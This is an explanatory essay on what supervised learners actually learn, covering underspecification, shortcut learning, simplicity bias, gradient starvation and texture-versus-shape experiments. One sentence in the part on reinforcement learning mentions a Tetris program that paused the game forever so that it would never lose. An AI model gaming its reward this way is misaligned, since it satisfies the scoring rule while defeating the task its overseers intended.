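# What supervised learners actually learn: the evidence on how far designers understand and control it

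## What supervised learning asks of a model, and what it leaves open

Supervised learning builds computer programs from examples instead of written instructions. The designer gathers inputs with known right answers, labels each input with its answer, and runs a procedure that adjusts a general-purpose mathematical function until its outputs match the labels. The adjusted function is the model. Photographs labelled with the names of the animals they show can yield a model that names animals, and X-rays labelled with diagnoses can yield one that diagnoses. The method suits problems where people can recognise a right answer but cannot write down a rule for finding it.

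By themselves, training examples specify what the model should output only for the inputs they contain. Many functions agree on those inputs but differ on others, and training returns one of them. The designer did not write that function and usually cannot read it. The evidence on how far designers nonetheless understand and control it is very uneven.

### How training works

Most current models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable factors called weights, adds up the results and passes on the sum, usually after a small transformation. In what follows, *x* is an input, *y* is its label, θ is all the weights together and *f*θ(*x*) is the model's output. Training works as follows.

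1. The designer fixes the architecture (how many layers, how they connect) and sets the weights to random values.
2. The computer runs a batch of training inputs through the network.
3. A loss function turns the mismatch between outputs and labels into a single number. The usual choice for classification is cross-entropy: if the model gives the correct label a probability *p*, the loss on that example is −log *p*. That is about 0.01 when *p* is 0.99, and 4.6 when *p* is 0.01.
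4. The computer works out the gradient, which states for every weight how the average loss *L* would change if that weight rose slightly. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: θ ← θ − η∇*L*(θ), where η sets the size of the step. This is gradient descent.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, often many thousands of times.

In this loop, nobody specifies which properties of the input should matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than a hundred experts, describes the features inside such networks as patterns the model learns during training, not ones coded by hand. In an image model, early layers may respond to edges and deeper ones to faces or objects.

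Designers test a trained model on labelled examples held back from training. This held-out test may measure plain accuracy or the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which suits models that output a numerical score instead of a yes or no. The AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a model gives three patients with pneumonia the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two healthy patients 0.5 and 0.2. It correctly ranks five of the six possible pairs of a sick and a healthy patient, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

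Held-out examples come from the same source as the training examples. A model that has merely memorised its training set will do badly on them, but one that relies on some peculiarity of the source will do well because both sets share it.

### Which methods count as supervised

Image classification is the textbook case of supervised learning, and pretraining, the first stage in building a language model, has the same form. The input is a stretch of text and the label is the next token, usually a word or part of one. The text already contains the labels, so no one has to write them. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) treats both image classification and next-token prediction as proxy tasks that leave open how the model should solve them.

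Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example of what pretraining alone produces. Given the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. This is plausible as web text but poor as an answer to a question. Developers therefore use supervised fine-tuning, in which they train the model further on a smaller, chosen set of prompts paired with good responses. The labels are now the words of those responses, and the loss is computed as before.

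Unlike supervised learning, reinforcement learning gives the model no right answer to copy. The model produces an output, a scoring rule returns a reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. This method has its own kinds of failure, as when a Tetris program learned to pause the game so that it would never lose. Lambert lists two uses of reinforcement learning that follow supervised fine-tuning in a modern language model, one driven by human preferences and the other by answers that a computer can check. The preference method usually involves supervised learning too, because it relies on a second model that developers fit to human comparisons. A current chatbot is a product of both methods, so evidence about supervised learning applies to only part of its training.

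### Intended function, learned function, shortcut

The *intended function* is the rule from inputs to outputs that the designer wants the model to follow for every input it may receive. The *learned function* is the rule the trained model computes. A *feature* is a property of the input that the model responds to, whether or not a person would notice it. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, for example because the new data comes from a different hospital, camera or season.

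A *shortcut* is a decision rule that works on the training data and similar test data but fails where the intended function would not. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that there is still no unified formal definition. Steinmann and colleagues propose one in which the designer counts some input features as relevant to the task. A correlation between any other feature and the label is spurious, and a shortcut arises when the model bases its output on such a correlation.

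Such correlations have two origins in their scheme. Some exist in the world. Water birds spend more time near water, so the background of a photograph helps to predict the species. Others come from the way people collected the data, as when one photographer's signature happens to appear only on the pictures of water birds. In the scheme, whether a feature is spurious also depends on the designer's purpose. If the designer had wanted to sort the same photographs by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the shape of the beak the spurious one.

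### Stars and moons

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple dataset of 4,000 images, each 200 by 200 pixels, half with a star and half with a moon. Stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left quarter, and moons in the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller than the stars, so shape, position and size each predicted the label without error.

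The researchers trained a network on these images. It had three layers of 1,024 units, with each unit connected to every unit in the next layer. It classified all the training images correctly and did well on new images with the same arrangement. Then they tested it on 2,000 images in which stars and moons could appear anywhere. Accuracy fell to 51.0%, about what guessing would give, because the network had learned to classify the images by the position of the shapes. A person would almost certainly have sorted the same images by shape, but nothing in the training data favours shape over position.

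They use this example to develop a nested classification of decision rules. The widest set holds every possible rule, including useless ones. The second holds the rules that fit the training data, including some that fit nothing else. The third holds the rules that also pass a held-out test, including shortcuts. The innermost set holds the intended solution, which keeps working when the data change. The table shows how five rules for stars and moons would fare.

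| Rule | Training images | Held-out images | Position randomised | Size randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Star" if any pixel is white | guessing | guessing | guessing | guessing |
| Recall each training image, guess on others | right | guessing | guessing | guessing |
| Go by position | right | right | guessing | right |
| Count the white pixels | right | right | right | unreliable |
| Go by shape | right | right | right | right |

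The last three rows are identical in the first two columns, so no number of extra held-out images would separate those rules. Only a test that breaks the link between position and label, or between size and label, can separate them, and the tester has to think of the right link to break.

Geirhos and colleagues also trained a convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors across the whole image. This one averaged the results over the image before classifying it, which discards most information about position. It scored 100% on both the training images and the images with random positions. This is good evidence that architecture affects which rule a network learns. Architecture is part of inductive bias, which is whatever leads a learning method to select one function over another that fits the data equally well. The result is weaker evidence that the network learned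 shape, because counting white pixels would also have given a perfect score on a test that randomised position but didn't change size.

### Three ways to go wrong

People who say that a model "learned the wrong thing" may have any of three different troubles in mind, and the remedies differ.

Labels may not record what the designer wants the model to predict. Amazon trained a tool on past human decisions to pick out strong job candidates from their résumés, and it came to prefer men. Geirhos and colleagues report that removing applicants' names did not help, because the model could infer gender from other details, such as the names of women's colleges. They classify this as shortcut learning, which is partly right, but the labels recorded whom people had favoured rather than who would do the job well. A model that matched those labels perfectly for every future applicant would have reproduced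 the old preference, so the designer has to change the labels rather than collect more data of the same kind.

Labels may also be entirely correct and still fit several functions. Every training example labeled as a star was a star, but the training method produced a function the designers had not intended. Designers' control is limited because the data, architecture and loss they supply do not ensure that the model learns the intended function.

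The remaining limit is on *understanding*. Training produces a definite function, but people may be unable to say what it is. Anyone with the file can look up each weight and follow every multiplication. But the plain network for stars and moons has about 41 million weights in its first layer alone (40,000 pixels times 1,024 units), and reading them would not reveal that the network uses position to tell the shapes apart. Geirhos and colleagues discovered this by moving the shapes and observing how the network behaved. The *International AI Safety Report* states that the inner workings of today's large general-purpose models "remain poorly understood".

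A designer can control what a model learns without understanding the trained model, or the reverse. The design of the convolutional network ruled out a position rule before training began, so nobody had to inspect the weights to know that the network hadn't learned one. A designer may also find out exactly which shortcut a model uses and still not know how to train the next one without it. Evidence that inspection fails is therefore not evidence that steering fails, or vice versa.

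### The network that learned the weather

For decades teachers and writers have illustrated all this with a story about tanks. In a common version, the US Army trains a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks among trees. The researchers train it on half of their 200 photographs, and it classifies the other half perfectly. When the Pentagon tries its own photographs, the network does no better than chance. Somebody eventually notices that all the original photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all those without on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

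The tank incident probably never happened. The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* (2011, since revised), collected dozens of versions and found that they contradict one another on almost everything, including the date (the 1960s, the 1980s or the Gulf War), the tanks (American, Soviet or plywood) and the cue the network used (cloud, shadow, time of day or badly developed film). No version traces back to a firsthand report. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, two critics of AI research, published the story in 1992 and called it a "legend", but Hubert Dreyfus repeated it in a book that same year without using that word.

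Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall did work on tank recognition at the company Philco-Ford in the early 1960s, where they built a layered classifier for aerial photographs. Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. In an email that a commenter posted in a LessWrong forum discussion, *machine learning and unintended consequences*, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin described a talk he had heard about half a century earlier on a network that detected tanks. He wrote that he had stood up to suggest that the network was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. Branwen's guess is that Fredkin heard about Kanal and Randall's system and that people retelling the story turned his objection into a finding. This is plausible, but it relies on Fredkin's memory decades after the talk. Fredkin did not say that anyone confirmed his suspicion, and a 1962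 report from the Philco-Ford project describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness from the images.

Branwen accepts that biased datasets are real but thinks the story exaggerates the danger, because engineers now vary brightness at random during training and usually start from networks already trained on a million or more varied images. He cites a 2011 comparison by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros, in which a car classifier trained on one image collection dropped from 57% to 36% on another, a serious loss but not a collapse. He worries more about wrong objectives, because better data do not fix them. Geirhos and colleagues hold that even very large datasets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts. Both positions can be true, since Branwen's is about how often systems fail outright and theirs is about whether opportunities for shortcuts exist.

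A newer popular story, about a network that was supposed to distinguish wolves from huskies but learned to detect snow, has a similar weakness. The network existed, but *An AI System Does Not Always Do as We Intended* (2019) points out that its makers deliberately trained it on bad data to see how people would react to it. It shows that a network can learn to detect snow when someone arranges for snow to predict the label, but an experiment of this type cannot show how often ordinary data contain such a correlation.

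Branwen quotes a better case from the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich, about his own project. His team photographed 54 classes of insects in vials of alcohol, one box, and therefore one class, at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and differed from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a saliency map (a picture marking the parts of an image that most affect a model's output) indicated that it was using the bubbles instead of the insects. Nobody planted that cue, and Dietterich reported the problem himself. Still, this is a single case, and the diagnosis depends on a saliency map, a tool whose own reliability needs testing.

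## Why the training data do not settle which function is learned

Suppose a designer wants a rule that takes ten yes-or-no inputs and gives one yes-or-no answer. The inputs can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. The designer correctly labels 900 of these cases for training and another 50 for testing, and the trained model gets all 950 right. The other 74 cases have no labels, and the answer to each could be yes or no, so 2⁷⁴ different functions match all 950 labels. That is about 19 sextillion (19 followed by 21 zeros), and only one of them is the intended function. Real tasks leave far more cases unlabeled. A black-and-white picture of just 10 by 10 pixels can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms, and no dataset covers more than a tiny fraction of them.

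The arithmetic is right, but it gives the number of candidate functions, not the probability that training returns any one of them. If training picked uniformly at random among the 2⁷⁴ functions, the model would get about half of the 74 unlabelled cases right, and trained models usually do far better on new cases. Anyone who draws conclusions from such a count, including conclusions about the goals of future AI systems, also has to say which functions training tends to return.

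### What a held-out test guarantees

A perfect score on a held-out test is informative even though 2⁷⁴ functions could have earned it. Suppose the designer drew the 50 test cases at random from the 124 outside the training set, after training had fixed the function. A function with six or more errors among those 124 would get a perfect score at most about 4% of the time. A perfect score is therefore good evidence that the function makes at most five errors on the 124 cases.

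Hoeffding's inequality is the standard tool for larger tests. If *n* test cases come independently from one source, the chance that the measured accuracy is off by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2*n*ε²). Setting that chance to 5% gives ε = √(ln 40 / (2*n*)), which is 0.0136 when *n* is 10,000. So a model that scores 92% on 10,000 held-out cases has a true accuracy between about 90.6% and 93.4%, with 95% confidence. The formula does not depend on the number of weights or anything else about how the model works. If a designer tries 1,000 models on the same test and keeps the best one, the margin widens only to 2.3 points.

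"True accuracy" here means accuracy on an unlimited number of further cases from the same source. A shortcut that agrees with the intended function on 99% of that source's cases will correctly score about 99%. At another source, where the cue no longer predicts the label, the same function may score 50% or even 0%, and the inequality doesn't rule this out. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, conclude that scores on data from the training source cannot show which of several models will do best elsewhere, unless the designer adds a further assumption. The "underspecification gap" is their term for the difference between the information in a dataset and the information a model needs to perform as desired.

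### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same difficulty about human reasoning in the 1950s and called it the new riddle of induction. Every emerald that anyone has examined was green, so people expect the next one to be green. Goodman invented the word *grue* for anything that is either green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. If that date is the start of next year, every emerald examined so far is grue as well as green, and the record supports "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green". But if all emeralds are grue, the first one dug up after New Year will be blue rather than green.

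Most people's complaint about grue, that it is a contrived word with a date in its definition, is weaker than it looks, because which words need a date depends on the language one starts with. The word *bleen* applies to things that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to define green as "grue if examined before the date, bleen if not", and would think that the English word was the one with a date in it. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Speaks, 2006) discusses this complaint and two others, about how grue is defined and whether it picks out a natural property.

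In the star-and-moon images, shape and position both fit the training data, just as green and grue both fit the emeralds seen so far. People choose shape because of their own inductive bias. The plain network had a different bias and learned position.

### No free lunch, and a reply

David Wolpert proved this as a theorem in the 1990s. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate it with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight kinds of bowl and 2⁸ = 256 ways to label them tasty or not tasty. After someone has tried six kinds, four possible labellings of the other two remain. Whatever a learner predicts for those two, it is right about both under one labelling, right about only one under two labellings, and wrong about both under the fourth, so its average error over the four is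 1/2.

Every other learner has the same average, for any number of inputs and any training set that leaves some cases unseen. A method that picks the rule with the most training errors does as well on this measure as one that picks the rule with the fewest. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) applies the result to two scientists who choose in different ways among the same learning algorithms, and concludes that nobody has an a priori reason to prefer one scientist's hypothesis to the other's.

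The argument's weak point is that it averages over all labellings with equal weight, which amounts to assuming that every unseen label is a coin toss unaffected by the earlier labels. Nobody could learn anything in such a world, so all methods come out equal in it. Wolpert held that anyone who prefers other weights must justify them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that his equal weights need justification too. They keep a weaker result that doesn't depend on weights. For any fixed rule that turns data alone into predictions, there is some situation in which it does badly and another rule does well. Every such rule therefore has an inductive bias that will not suit every problem.

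On their account, a learning method can still have a guarantee relative to a model class, which is the set of functions the designer lets it choose from. Suppose the method picks the function with the fewest training errors from a finite class *F*. With *n* independent training examples, its expected error exceeds that of the best function in the class by at most √(ln|*F*| / 2*n*), whatever distribution the data come from. For a million functions and 10,000 examples, this bound is 2.6 percentage points. A method that picks the function with the most training errors has an expected error within the same distance of the *worst* function's. Picking the function with the fewest errors is therefore the better method, given the class, but the designer has to justify the choice of class.

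This reply works well for small classes but much less well for neural networks. If the class for the ten-input problem holds all 2¹⁰²⁴ functions, 900 examples give a bound of 63 percentage points, which is useless because random guessing has an error rate of only 50%. Sterkenburg and Grünwald grant that modern networks can represent practically any function, so the class no longer expresses the designer's assumptions. They write that in deep learning there is "no crisp separation between inductive bias and learning algorithm". Different versions of the training procedure can give the same network weights that fit the data equally well but produce very different outputs on new cases.

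### The pull toward simple functions

If neither the data nor the function class determines which function is learned, the network and its training must have a bias of their own. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured this bias in a network small enough that a large random sample could contain the same function more than once. The network had seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one output. Seven such inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions (about 3 × 10³⁸), and the network can express almost all of them.

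The researchers set the network's weights at random, without training it, up to ten billion times and counted how often each function came up. Some functions came up many times, whereas if all functions had been equally likely, almost certainly none would have come up twice. The frequencies fit a curve on which the most common function takes up about 1% of all random settings and the rarest is about 39 orders of magnitude less likely. Ten billion draws cover only the upper part of that range, so the rest is extrapolated. The common functions were also simple, meaning that the list of each function's 128 outputs compresses well.

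Valle Pérez and colleagues extend their findings from random networks to trained ones by assuming that gradient descent is about equally likely to reach any of the weight settings that fit the training data. If so, training is more likely to find simple functions because they occupy much more of the space of possible weights. In a larger image network, with random weights and 1,000 photographs as inputs, simpler functions were again more probable. The small network also generalised poorly when the researchers trained it on a complicated target, as one would expect if generalisation depends on the bias towards simple functions.

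This bias explains why the 2⁷⁴ candidates are less alarming than they look, but not why the learned function should be the intended one. If a training set happens to contain only cases in which inputs 3 and 7 agree, "copy input 3" and "copy input 7" both fit it and are equally simple. A preference for simplicity then rules out almost every other candidate but doesn't distinguish between these two. A better-chosen preference wouldn't suit every task either. A preference for shape would have helped with the stars and moons, but Teney and colleagues point out that putting colour first may be sensible for traffic signs.

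### Two cues for one label

In a small enough problem, we can calculate exactly how much a trained model relies on each of two equally reliable features. Let the label *y* be +1 or −1. Every training example has an intended feature, *x*₁ = *y*, and a cue, *x*₂ = 3*y*, which is just as reliable but three times as large. The model is logistic regression, a network with a single unit. It computes the score *s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ and predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. Both weights start at zero.

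The cross-entropy loss on an example is ln(1 + e^(−*ys*)). On every training example *ys* equals *w*₁ + 3*w*₂, a quantity called the margin, *m*. Taking the gradient, one step of training changes the weights by

Δ*w*₁ = η*p* × 1 and Δ*w*₂ = η*p* × 3, where *p* = 1 / (1 + e^*m*).

Here *p* is the probability the model assigns to the wrong label. It shrinks during training, but it multiplies both changes, so every step adds three times as much to *w*₂ as to *w*₁. Both weights start at zero, so *w*₁ = *c* and *w*₂ = 3*c* throughout training, with *c* growing. The table gives the score in units of *c*, positive when it favors the right label.

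| Situation | From the intended feature | From the cue | Total | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue as in training | 1 | 9 | 10 | all right |
| Cue absent | 1 | 0 | 1 | all right |
| Cue reversed | 1 | −9 | −8 | all wrong |

The cue accounts for nine-tenths of the score because its size enters twice, once in the feature and once in the weight. When a cue of size *k* is reversed, the score is 1 − *k*², so any cue larger than the intended feature will determine the score's sign.

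The cue's scale determined which weights the model learned. Any weights with *w*₁ + 3*w*₂ above zero fit the labels on every training and held-out example, including the pair (1, 0), which ignores the cue. If the designer had recorded the cue in units three times as large, the two weights would have stayed equal and a reversed cue would have given a score of exactly zero.

In the middle row, where the cue is gone, the model still answers every case correctly, so a tester who only deleted the cue would conclude that the model had learned the intended feature. The model did learn that feature, but only as a minor contributor to its output. A designer who knows about the cue can add training examples in which it has the wrong sign. With enough further training, the model will then get all the examples right, because weights that rely on *x*₁ fit all of them.

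### How one feature starves another

The cue also slows learning of the intended weight, because the size of each step depends on the remaining error, through the shrinking factor *p*, and the cue removes most of that error. With η = 1, *p* starts at 0.5, and the first step produces an intended weight of 0.5, a cue weight of 1.5 and a margin of 5. Then *p* falls to 0.0067, so the second step barely changes the weights. Without the cue, the first step would have given a margin of only 0.5 and left *p* at 0.38, and the second step would have changed the intended weight 56 times as much.

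*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name *gradient starvation* for this effect, in a setting where frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki and colleagues defined it more generally, saying that one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained model's response to the second. They proved that this happens when a stronger and a weaker feature overlap slightly in the training examples. The proof covers two features, two classes and very wide networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. It does not cover ordinary networks, so the evidence for them has to come from experiments.

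In one experiment, a network with 500 hidden units learned to separate two curved groups of points in a plane. When the points were shifted slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the groups, the network relied only on horizontal position. The researchers trained for longer, changed the optimiser and the architecture, and tried several standard ways of discouraging overfitting, but the network still did not learn the curved boundary.

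In another experiment, a network had to sort handwritten digits into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). The colour of the digit agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. The network's accuracy was 91.1% in training and 23.7% in the test, whereas a network trained on grey digits reached 73.0% in the test. This is weaker evidence of starvation than the experiment with points in the plane, because colour predicted the training labels better than shape did. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them.

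Pezeshki and colleagues argue that starvation can help when the dominant feature is still reliable in use, because ignoring weaker features protects the network from fitting noise. They illustrate the harmful case with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can fit the book by learning chess or by following the arrows. In their view, following the arrows does no harm by itself, but a network that has learned to follow them has no error left from which to learn chess.

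### Language models with the same loss

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that the training data do not settle which function a language model learns either, even if the model trains on so much text that few situations are new to it. The loss averages over text in proportion to how often it occurs, so what a model does with text that never occurs cannot affect the loss.

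Their demonstration uses an artificial language with two rules. Each sentence must have equal numbers of a's and b's, and every a must come before every b, as in "aabb". The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it never appears in the training data, but a model can still follow the first rule by completing it so that the numbers of a's and b's match. The researchers trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) in three ways and counted how often the models did this.

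| Training | Loss on held-out text | Completions with matching numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
| With extra examples that break the first rule | 0.0223 | 0% |
| With extra examples that keep it | 0.0199 | 83% |

The models have nearly the same loss but behave very differently. Producing the second and third models required special examples, so the comparison proves that such functions exist, but not that ordinary training would find them. Still, the ordinary runs alone ranged from 34% to 63%.

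Most real prompts are rare rather than impossible, and a weaker form of the argument still applies to rare prompts. If one training text in a million has some unusual form, raising a model's loss on such texts by 10, which is an enormous amount, raises its average loss by only 0.00001. Reizinger and colleagues prove a result of this kind for in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They show that a standard mathematical model of this ability has other models arbitrarily close to it that fail at the task once the prompt is long enough.

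The paper suggests that it may be "a feature, not a bug" that the loss leaves more than one function possible, provided that researchers find out which inductive biases determine the one learned. An untrained network completed none of the odd prompts correctly. Ordinary training raised this to 43.7%, although the loss did not reward correct completions of these prompts, so some inductive bias favoured a useful solution.

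### The case that these biases are ordinary and helpful

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that much of what people find strange about neural networks, such as their ability to fit pure noise and still do well on real data, also occurs in simple models and has had an explanation for decades. His example is a polynomial with terms up to the 150th power and a penalty on each term that grows with its power. It fits a straight line to points that lie on one, but it can also pass through every point in a set of pure noise. The model can represent nearly anything, but it uses higher-power terms only when the data require them. Wilson calls this kind of preference a *soft inductive bias*.

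He also has a guarantee to offer. Before seeing the data, an analyst gives each function *h* a weight *P*(*h*), with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate of every function is at most

training error + √((ln(1/*P*(*h*)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*).

If simple functions get more weight, a model that fits the data and compresses to a small file must do well on new cases. Wilson cites a bound based on this reasoning, which puts the error of a network with millions of parameters at no more than 16.6%, with 95% confidence, on a standard set of small photographs. In reply to the no-free-lunch theorems, he argues that real problems are not a uniform sample of all possible problems but tend to have simple structure, as do the functions that networks favour.

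This is a persuasive explanation of why held-out scores are so often good. It does not solve the shortcut problem, because "true error" in the formula means error on data from the same source as the training data, as in Hoeffding's inequality. In the two-cue problem, weights in the ratio 1 to 3 are simple and fit perfectly, so the formula would give a very low bound on their true error.

Wilson argues that gradient descent is not the main source of the bias towards some functions over others. He cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until some fitted the training data, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones. The two-cue problem partly supports him. If one draws the direction of (*w*₁, *w*₂) at random and keeps only weights that fit the training examples, about 80% of those kept fail when the cue reverses. Gradient descent from zero raises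 the failure rate to 100%, but the sizes of the features already account for most of the bias.

None of these results predicts which function a given network will learn from a given dataset. Nobody can calculate Wilson's bound until the network has been trained and compressed, and Wilson says researchers are at an early stage in understanding how scale and other factors shape a network's biases. The measurements by Valle Pérez and colleagues link a function's probability to its simplicity, but nobody can compute the shortest description of a function in general, and the practical substitutes they tried do not always agree. Using the starvation theorem requires knowing the strength of each feature in advance. A few lines of algebra solved the two-cue problem because both cues and their sizes were given, but photographs and pages of text do not come with such a list.

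## Experiments that plant a misleading cue

Researchers can make up for the missing list of features by adding a feature of their own, a cue that they tie to the label in the training data. They train a model in the usual way, then test it on data in which the cue no longer goes with the label. The model's errors show how much it relied on the cue.

In *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance*, Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2023) gave each of the ten handwritten digits its own colour, with slight variation, and trained a deep network to name the digits. It scored 99.90% on new digits coloured in the same way but only 38.41% on ordinary ones. The same kind of network scored 99.62% on ordinary digits when trained on them, so it could learn to read digits without the colour cue. A much simpler network trained on the coloured digits dropped less, to 61.73% on ordinary ones, so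 extra capacity did not protect against the misleading cue in this experiment.

They also planted a texture cue by repainting the photographs in each of 200 classes in a style unique to that class. Accuracy was 88.0% on photographs repainted this way and 0.5% on ordinary photographs, the same as random guessing among 200 classes.

Dagaev and colleagues use three kinds of test in their later experiments. A *congruent* test keeps the cue as it was in training, a *neutral* test removes it, and an *incongruent* test attaches it to the wrong class. As in the two-cue problem, a neutral test alone can miss a heavy reliance on the cue. Researchers can also shuffle the cue at random among the test examples. Unchanged accuracy then means the model was ignoring the cue, while a drop to chance means it was using little else.

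### A cat with the skin of an elephant

The best-known experiment of this kind put the misleading cue in the test images, not the training data. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested convolutional networks already trained to classify ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. An object's shape and texture agree in ordinary photographs, so the researchers made them conflict with software that repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another. A cat's outline might be filled with elephant skin, for example. They made 1,280 such images from 16 everyday categories and showed them to ten people and four networks.

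Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape. For the networks, the share was 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16).

ResNet-50 could learn to use shape. Its shape share rose to 81% when the researchers retrained it on a version of ImageNet in which every photograph was repainted in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. Ordinary ImageNet had not required the network to use shape. A modified network that could only pool evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the outline of most objects, still had the right class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but for only 10.0% of the repainted ones.

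The order in which a network sees clear and unclear pictures affects how much it relies on shape. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, began training with blurred, faded, low-contrast photographs and gradually sharpened them, roughly as a child's eyesight develops. ResNet-50's shape share rose from 0.34 to 0.90. A milder version reached 0.70 and classified 65.0% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 63.0% for the standard network. When the researchers used the same range of image quality in shuffled order, the network made fewer decisions by shape.

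### Is it really texture?

The 22% figure for ResNet-50 became famous, but critics have since found several flaws in the test behind it. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the repainting covers the background as well as the object, so the picture contains more texture than shape. The "texture" also includes colour and fragments of outline. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

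*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the complaint about backgrounds. Removing the foreign texture from the background raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as training on repainted images did, even though the networks hadn't changed.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) also criticise how the shape share is calculated, in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. A model that recognises the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same shape share as one that recognises them in 80% and 20%. They built a new test from 6,000 images, with shapes and textures that people could recognise more reliably, and measured how highly a model ranked the right answer among all the classes it knows. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the old test and 0.49, almost neutral, on the new one.

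Burgert and colleagues weakened one kind of information at a time, without setting cues against each other, and measured how much of its normal accuracy each model kept. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up the object's overall outline, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up the object's parts. They smoothed away texture with a filter and removed colour by converting the images to grey. Twenty people took the same test.

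| Share of normal accuracy kept | Outline disrupted | Parts disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

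On this evidence, the older network depended mainly on small pieces of shape, such as an ear or a wheel, and did so far more than people do. The test is imperfect, because shuffling creates artificial edges between the pieces, and because some modern training recipes distort images in similar ways, which would have trained the newer models on images like those in the test. But the two ResNet-50 rows show very different results for the same architecture, so the training recipe clearly matters a lot.

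The older networks did reach high accuracy on ordinary photographs by giving visual cues different weight than people do, but these findings show that "networks see texture, people see shape" is too simple a description of the difference.

Newer vision models are closer to people, though how close depends on the test. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, gave the original conflict images to models that combine vision with a language model. Their shape shares ranged from about 53% to 74% when they picked a label from a list. Asking for shape or texture in the prompt could move one model's share between 49% and 72%. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) still found a preference for texture in standard vision networks, but a marked shift towards shape in networks trained with language guidance. *Not Too Generative,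 Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that models trained to generate images lean more towards shape than traditional convolutional networks do.

The gap was wider in a harder test, in which Lu and colleagues used pictures of landscapes and street scenes whose elements are arranged to form a hidden shape that people see easily. GPT-4o named the shape in 15.2% of the pictures and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 21.2%, even when prompted to look for it. The researchers' own small network, trained on the blurred-to-sharp sequence, reached 36.2%. Stronger models have since replaced both commercial models.

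### Two cues that both work

In natural photographs, nobody knows exactly how well shape or texture predicts the label. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, avoided this problem by building images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a small colour photograph in the bottom half. One class always paired a zero with a car, and the other a one with a truck. Either half was enough to do the task, and a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

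Four standard image networks trained on the combined pictures all scored 100%. The researchers then shuffled the photographs, so that a zero might sit above a truck, and the networks' outputs hardly changed. When they shuffled the digits instead, the networks did no better than guessing, because they had learned to use the digits and ignore the photographs.

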